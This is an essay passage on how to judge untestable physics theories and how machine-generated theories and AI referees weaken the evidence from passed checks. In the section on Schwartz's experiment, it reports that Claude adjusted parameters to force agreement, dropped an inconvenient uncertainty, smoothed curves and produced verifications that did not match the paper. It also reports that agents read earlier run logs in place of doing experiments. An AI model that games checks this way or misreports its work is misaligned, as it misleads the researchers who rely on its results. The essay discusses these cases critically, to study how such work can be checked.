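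Dawid replies that the best reason to work on a theory is that it is likely to be viable. He also thinks knowing this is valuable in itself. A medical researcher may ultimately care only about finding a cure that works, but people do fundamental physics to know about the world. It's worth knowing that a comet probably wiped out the dinosaurs even if nobody can ever settle the matter. In a more recent article, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid observes that string theorists now tend to defend their work as worth pursuing and seldom say in public that the theory is probably right. He attributes this to earlier overconfidence about completing the theory, and says the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

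Cabrera seems closer to right about what the arguments can do at present. Even an unlikely theory can be worth years of work, so an increase from 0.275 to 0.32 doesn't change whether string theory is worth pursuing. But Dawid is right that belief still matters. Anyone deciding how many people should work on string theory, and how many on its rivals, needs at least a rough idea of how likely each theory is to be true.

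### Simplicity and beauty

Physicists often give beauty as a simpler reason for trusting a theory. Dawid leaves it off his list. Nobody can measure beauty or elegance, and someone who infers that a theory is viable because it is beautiful has made no observation about the world that connects the two. Hossenfelder reaches a similar conclusion in her 2018 book *Lost in Math*. Nowry quotes her as saying that she found no mathematical basis for simplicity, naturalness or elegance, and that each in the end "brought back subjective, human values".

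Preferring a simpler theory can sometimes be justified without appealing to beauty. Suppose one theory allows only a single value for some quantity, while another allows a hundred and gives no reason to expect one over another. If the measured value is the one the first theory requires, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 100, because it made the narrower prediction. This reasoning can also support an untested theory, which must still reproduce existing measurements.

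Simplicity is a weak argument for trusting string theory. Physics World's *String theory under scrutiny* notes that even radical critics could credit the theory with elegance and simplicity, because it has only one basic kind of object. But the theory allows some 10⁵⁰⁰ universes, so it is far from simple if simplicity is judged by how much a theory risks being proved wrong.

The argument from beauty is more speculative. Latham Boyle, a physicist who thinks string theorists have taken a wrong turn, nevertheless told Wolchover that string theory is one of a few special mathematical objects that people keep coming back to from different directions. He takes this as a hint that the theory may be one of the ingredients of nature, and adds that the laws of physics have become more beautiful as physicists have understood them better. For example, Paul Dirac found his 1928 equation for the electron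 largely by looking for a mathematically satisfactory way to combine quantum mechanics with special relativity. The equation led him to predict antimatter, which Carl Anderson discovered in 1932.

Dawid is sceptical of the related idea that a theory deserves trust if it leads to a lot of new mathematics. Geometry in many dimensions was fertile for nineteenth-century mathematicians because it went beyond the space they lived in. The theory of vortex atoms also led to good mathematics, though it was wrong. Boyle's point about the laws of physics is stronger because it appeals to a record, but physicists' taste has changed along with their theories. They learned to find curved spacetime and quantum fields beautiful partly because those theories worked, so it's not very surprising that successful theories look beautiful to them now.

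Johannes Kepler had very good taste in theories, but it misled him at least once. In 1596 he explained the number of planets and the sizes of their orbits by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, between the spheres of the six planets then known. The idea was wrong, though he was fond of it all his life. He also wanted the planets to move in circles, but his best circular orbit for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler trusted the observations, gave up the circle and eventually found that the orbit is an ellipse.

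## How machine authorship changes the evidence

Kepler wrote that he had gone through one of his calculations for Mars at least seventy times. Each round took pages of arithmetic, so in several years he could try only a handful of ideas about the orbit. An AI system can try thousands in an afternoon. This makes passing a check weaker evidence that a theory is right, because even a check that rejects nearly every wrong theory will pass some if it is applied to enough of them.

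### What a passed check is worth

Suppose there are four checks on a theory of quantum gravity, and a wrong theory has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. If the checks are independent, 1 wrong theory in 10,000 passes all of them. Now suppose a machine produces 100,000 wrong theories and one right one, which passes all four checks. About 10 of the wrong theories pass too, so a theory that has passed has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the right one.

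Passing the four checks still multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 10,000, but a machine's theory starts with worse odds. If careful physicists produce one right theory for every 1,000 wrong ones, a theory of theirs that passes has 10 to 1 odds of being right, or a probability of about 91%. A machine that produces 100,000 wrong theories would need 100 right ones to match this, but there is presumably only one right fundamental theory (apart from different ways of writing it). Once the machine has found it, every further candidate makes the odds worse. If the machine never finds it, about 10 wrong theories still pass.

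The four checks are probably not independent, either. Carlip suspects that the entropy of a black hole follows largely from general relativity. If half of the wrong theories that recover general relativity also get the entropy right, 50 wrong theories pass instead of 10, and the 9% falls to 2%.

A reader usually can't do this calculation, because the 100,000 failures aren't published. Shalyt and colleagues write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", and consider it harder to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who doubts that people could understand a final theory, has a similar complaint about the automated "AI scientists" that several companies have announced since 2024. He finds their successes a bit forced, since one can run thousands of trials and call the best one interesting.

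### Revising until the checks pass

So far each theory has had only one try, but a machine can revise a theory that fails and test it again. If every revision has a fresh 1 in 10 chance of passing a check, the chance of passing within 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance of passing all four checks this way is about 60%, as long as fixing one problem doesn't bring back another. About 60,000 of the 100,000 wrong theories would then pass, so passing would be almost no evidence that a theory is right.

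Human theorists also adjust theories to match results they already know. In loop quantum gravity, they chose the value of the Immirzi parameter, γ, so that the theory would give the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy of black holes. But a machine can keep revising a theory after a person would have tired of it.

Checks that the machine never saw can restore much of the evidence. Suppose that the physicists keep some further checks to themselves, each again with a 1 in 10 chance of passing a wrong theory, and apply them once, after the machine has stopped revising:

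| Withheld checks | Wrong theories that pass | Chance that a passing theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 14% |

A withheld check works only once. If the machine revises its theory after being told that it failed, that check is no better than those that were never withheld.

Physicists also can't easily withhold published results from a model trained on most of the physics literature. The black hole entropy formula is in thousands of papers, and Sen's logarithmic corrections are in dozens. A withheld check therefore has to use an unpublished result. Physicists could produce one by calculating the logarithmic correction for some unusual black hole from general relativity, keeping the answer to themselves, and then checking what the new theory gives. A theory adjusted to fit the published cases would probably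 get it wrong. But every theory that reduces to general relativity gets it right, so this check can't test what a theory claims about the Planck scale.

### A paper written by Claude under supervision

Schwartz learned from experience how a machine can spoil a check. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 do a complete calculation in particle physics, and Anthropic published his account the following March. He gave Claude only written instructions, never edited its files and never showed it his own calculations. He chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, one he was confident he could solve himself.

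The problem concerns collisions of electrons and positrons. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the debris. It is 0 if everything flies off in two opposite directions and 1 if the debris spreads out evenly. Three particles can't produce a value above 0.75, so the predicted distribution has a kink there, and near the kink the usual approximations give nonsense. Schwartz wanted a prediction that works at the kink.

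In three days Claude produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and graphs in which the theory agreed with a simulation. When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the curves match instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ. A later graph was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude had dropped one because it came out too large, and had smoothed the resulting curve. When Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote documents that looked like verifications but contained coefficients that were nowhere in the paper.

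Agreement with a simulation is normally good evidence, because a wrong calculation rarely agrees. But if the author adjusts a calculation until it agrees, even a wrong one will nearly always agree. Claude's graphs had lost their value as evidence for the same reason as the four checks above.

The worst mistake was in the central formula, which breaks the calculation into simpler pieces. Claude had copied the formula unchanged from a different physical system, and everything that followed depended on it. Schwartz missed the mistake at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude then fixed the formula after a two-sentence prompt.

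Several standard cross-checks revealed more bugs. For example, the result must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that theorists introduce along the way, and it must reduce to a simpler approximation where that approximation is valid. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, while a student might take two weeks, but it didn't know which checks to do. This probably helped Schwartz, because Claude had not fitted its draft to the checks, so they could still reveal mistakes.

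He also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check the details, and took agreement among all three models as a good sign. But he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them could explain a stray log(4π), which is related to a textbook method of removing infinities.

After more than 110 drafts, the paper contained a new theorem and predictions that experimenters can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. He already knew the subject, so he could check every step himself, and he thinks the paper is correct because he did.

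### What has improved since

Later models are far better at calculating. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the models it tested failed to solve most of its research-level problems. That October, the best model in *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5, solved 30% of 50 problems about the theory of materials. Some old scores were low because the questions were bad. The News International reports that scores on six popular physics tests had been as low as 30% and rose to as much as 94% after researchers corrected the tests. But physicists also see clear progress in their own work. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) mentions that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a Turkish physicist's doctoral thesis, which had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

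It is less clear whether the models' reports of what they have checked have become more accurate. Most tests grade only the final answer, and a model can get that right while describing a check it never made. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems based on published theoretical work, makes the related point that a correct number doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid. Models must derive published results and then work out what happens when the conditions change. Their remaining failures include missing arguments and errors about a theory's structure, as well as bad algebra.

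### Measuring a machine where the answers are known

Readers who can't check an author's work can at least ask how often the author has been right before. Physicists can measure this for a machine by giving it problems they have already solved. The answers must not be public, or the machine may have memorized them.

TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 unpublished problems of which GPT-6 Astra solved 49, is the best measurement of this kind so far. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were hard to guess and easy to check. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed a calculation from a recent paper. In one problem, an agent has to find when information starts to leave a certain black hole. A published paper does this in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four, so the agent has to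 adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Doing so took one of the paper's authors about a day.

Each agent ran the whole set twice, once with access to the web and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The best models did nearly as well without web access, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so they must have memorised much of that literature. They made some of the same kinds of mistakes that Claude made for Schwartz. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper even though the question specified different data.

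Astra's first score was just under 90%, according to Kagan-Kans. When the researchers gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it answered that the experts' solutions were wrong. It was right every time, so roughly one in ten of the experts' answers had contained an error. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on black holes, had supplied one of the wrong answers.

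This is impressive, but nobody had the same reason to recheck the answers on which Astra and the experts agreed. Some of the experts had also used AI to help solve their problems, so they and Astra could have made the same mistake.

One failure in 50 doesn't pin down the error rate very well either. A model that gets 5% of such problems wrong would still score 49 or 50 more than a quarter of the time. The difference matters for a long argument. If a paper strings together 30 steps of this difficulty and any mistake ruins the result, the paper comes out right 55% of the time with an error rate of 2%, but only 21% of the time with a rate of 5%. (A good agent can do better than this by checking its steps against one another.)

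The problem that Astra failed gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. None of the other models solved it either. Physicists looking for a theory also work backwards, from what they observe to the laws behind it. But Chandra and colleagues admit that their question involved some play on words, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the result.

### Rediscovering what people already found

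A more direct test of whether machines can find theories is whether they can rediscover a known one. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving a model a 1911 knowledge cutoff and seeing whether it could find general relativity by itself. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as a sign of general intelligence.

The first attempts mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model called Machina Mirabilis whose training data ended in 1900. Its maker told it about several experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time and gave it a large hint, Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When he asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers included the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's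 idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

Such failures are weak evidence about modern systems. People had written far less by 1900 than a modern model is trained on, so a historical model is bound to be weaker. Successes would be hard to interpret as well, because later knowledge gets into the training data. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern preface. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1930, but it could answer some questions about the 1950s.

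Researchers can look for such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test how well a model predicts a description of each event and whether it can answer a question about it. As expected, descriptions of events after the cutoff are harder to predict. The researchers warn that this does not rule out a leak. A single paragraph about curved spacetime in the training data would be enough to invalidate the 1911 test.

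The 1911 cutoff also makes the test a little easier, because the model could read two of Einstein's early papers on gravity. The 1907 paper contained the idea behind the lift thought experiment, and the 1911 paper used that idea to predict that the Sun bends starlight, although the predicted angle was only half the correct one.

### Worlds with invented laws

An AI can't have learned the laws of a newly invented world from past science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds with laws unlike ours. Each world has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. A team of AI agents explores it for up to 24 hours and then submits a theory. One agent proposes hypotheses, another picks the most useful one to test, and a third carries out the experiment.

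GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology and genetics worlds. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months.

The scoring is too lenient for judging a theory that can't be tested. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted the best run. A model that finds a given rule 30% of the time finds it at least once in three runs 66% of the time. There was also no penalty for wrong rules, so a team that submits fifty rules, five of them right, gets full marks. This scoring makes sense for measuring what a model is capable of, but someone who reads a machine's theory and can't test it needs to know how many of its rules are false.

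ARIA had to keep the runs strictly apart, because agents with access to the logs of earlier attempts read those logs instead of doing experiments. Scientists who withhold a check from a machine must likewise make sure the machine can't access it.

In these worlds the agents can test whatever they like. A closer imitation of quantum gravity would limit them to experiments at low energies, and researchers would then compare the agents' theory with the hidden laws at high energies. Repeating this in many worlds would give a success rate for untested theories that includes all the failures, which the history of physics can't provide. But that rate would apply to worlds that people designed, and nobody knows how closely nature resembles them.

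### Explaining what never happened

In 2011 physicists in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The main cause turned out to be a loose cable, but by then theorists had published many explanations. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, cites this case and LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor from 2023, and proposes a test based on such cases. Researchers would invent a result that is surprising but not absurd and ask an AI system to explain it. The system couldn't find the explanation in the literature because the result never occurred, so Abram argues that a consistent explanation would be evidence of real creativity.

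If the same test shows that a machine explains invented results as convincingly as real ones, then the persuasiveness of its explanations is hardly evidence that they are true. In quantum gravity, for example, somebody could ask for a theory in which a black hole's entropy is a third of its area instead of a quarter. A good physicist would object that this conflicts with general relativity and Hawking's formula for a black hole's temperature. A machine that instead produces a smooth derivation of a third would probably have derived a quarter whether or not its theory implied it.

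Someone still has to judge whether each explanation is good. Abram points out that the judge may have to be at least as capable as the machine and may make the same mistakes, in which case explanations that are confident but nonsensical will pass the test.

### How far a record carries over

The case for relying on a machine's record when a question has no known answer is that much of the work is the same as for questions with known answers. Nearly half of the problems in TheoPhysEval come from quantum field theory, scattering amplitudes, gravitation, and holography and entanglement, and a paper on quantum gravity uses the same techniques. People often rely on human experts in this way. Particle physicists similarly test their methods on simulated collisions, where they know the truth, before they look at real data. Grosso and colleagues consider this a crucial advantage of the field but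 warn that errors in the simulation can carry through the whole analysis and produce false discoveries.

As that warning suggests, the main counterargument is that problems with known answers may not resemble unsolved ones, because somebody was able to solve them, usually with existing methods. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because a proposed solution would be fairly easy to check. GPT-6 Astra solved an estimated 14% of them. A lower score than on TheoPhysEval was to be expected, and a low score need not mean that a machine is unreliable, since it may report that it has failed. Readers need to know how often a claimed solution is wrong. Even the 14% is uncertain, because four AI models graded the solutions without an answer key.

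Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models can find patterns in data and derive consequences from axioms but are "structurally incapable" of coming up with new axioms. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, so he could not have reached it by finding patterns, and nobody can derive an axiom.

This seems too strong. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, and the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told reporters that it had introduced some small new abstractions in the process, which he called real conceptual progress. He is not an AI enthusiast, and he and his colleagues had found that a model shown many simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's law of gravity came up with a different wrong law for each (Zhang describes both cases). In any case, Zahavy's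 argument is about whether a machine can propose new axioms. A machine that proposes them easily would still need some way to tell which ones are true.

Training may make a machine's theory harder to judge. Developers reward a model for answers that its graders accept. The model mostly learns to be right when graders can check its answers, but if nobody can test a theory, graders can reward only what convinces them.

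Astra's record is therefore much stronger evidence for some claims than for others. If Astra reports that a theory gives a particular entropy, its results on TheoPhysEval are a decent reason to believe that calculation, especially if it is short. They give little reason to believe the theory itself. Chandra and colleagues say much the same about research in general, where a definite calculation comes only late, after somebody has built a theory and decided what question to study with it. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, and when asked for new problems they tend to focus on details that people find dull.

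### More papers for the same readers

Work done with AI reaches physicists as papers that somebody has to read. Kagan-Kans writes that AI has caused an explosion of new papers by speeding up many theorists' work. Karch keeps AI agents running around the clock, and Schwartz typically has four or five projects going at once.

Incremental papers have become especially cheap to produce. Chandra and colleagues note that researchers sometimes write one by changing the parameters of a published calculation, and Astra solved problems of that kind for less than three dollars each on average. People ask Schwartz why he doesn't publish a paper every two weeks. He sees no reason to, but he expects a flood of papers very soon. Abram interviewed a quantum physicist who already finds it hard to keep up with the literature and would like an AI that can judge whether papers are correct.

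Even someone who read every paper would not see the candidates that failed. A physicist who has generated a thousand theories will probably post only the two that passed the most checks. At present, nobody asks authors how many candidates they tried or how often they revised the one they published. Requiring them to say so would help, although they could lie.

### What AI referees catch

Machines can also do some of the reading. Karch began sending Astra his old papers, one a day, after it found the mistake in his answer. He told Kagan-Kans that it "has something to say" about almost every one. AI referees are quick, and they read a long appendix as carefully as the introduction. When Oppenheim examined Chandrasekaran's paper, they found many of the gaps for him. But the leading models of 2025 missed the flaw in Hsu's paper with GPT-5, where the algebra was mostly right but the conclusion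 was wrong.

An AI referee that finds fault with every paper also raises false alarms, which somebody has to sort out. Abram suggests measuring how good AI referees are by planting errors in papers. A flipped sign is too easy, because a program can find it without understanding any physics. It is better to apply a formula where it doesn't hold and then carry the mistake consistently through the rest of the paper. Telling a referee that a paper contains an error and asking where it is also makes the task much easier than asking whether the paper is correct. Asking whether it is correct is closer to real refereeing, since there may be no error to find.

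In these tests, a referee can appear to have failed when it finds a mistake that was already in the paper instead of the planted error.

### Why three models can be little better than one

Using several AI referees instead of one helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose three models each miss 20% of the errors in physics papers. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But suppose 10% of errors are of a kind that no model detects, and each model independently misses one in nine of the others. Each model still misses 20% overall, but now about 10% of errors get past all three, and adding ten more models would not bring this below 10%.

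Different models probably share blind spots because they learn from largely the same papers and textbooks, and so pick up the same habits and mistakes. For example, Claude, GPT and Gemini all failed to account for the log(4π). In TheoPhysEval, Astra, with web access, missed a problem that no other model solved either, so a second opinion from one of them would not have helped on that problem.

Planted errors can show how much models' blind spots overlap. If two models each miss 20 errors out of 100, they should have about four misses in common by chance. If they have fifteen in common, the second model adds little. Human referees also share blind spots, for similar reasons, but they come from rival schools, so a loop theorist will readily look for the weak point in a string theorist's assumptions.

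Checking a result with a different method can help more than checking it with another model. Abram recommends solving the same problem in two ways, for example with a simulation and an analytical approximation, and comparing the results. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance, so it also works for new theories. It fails if both calculations share the same misconception, which is more likely when one model sets up both.
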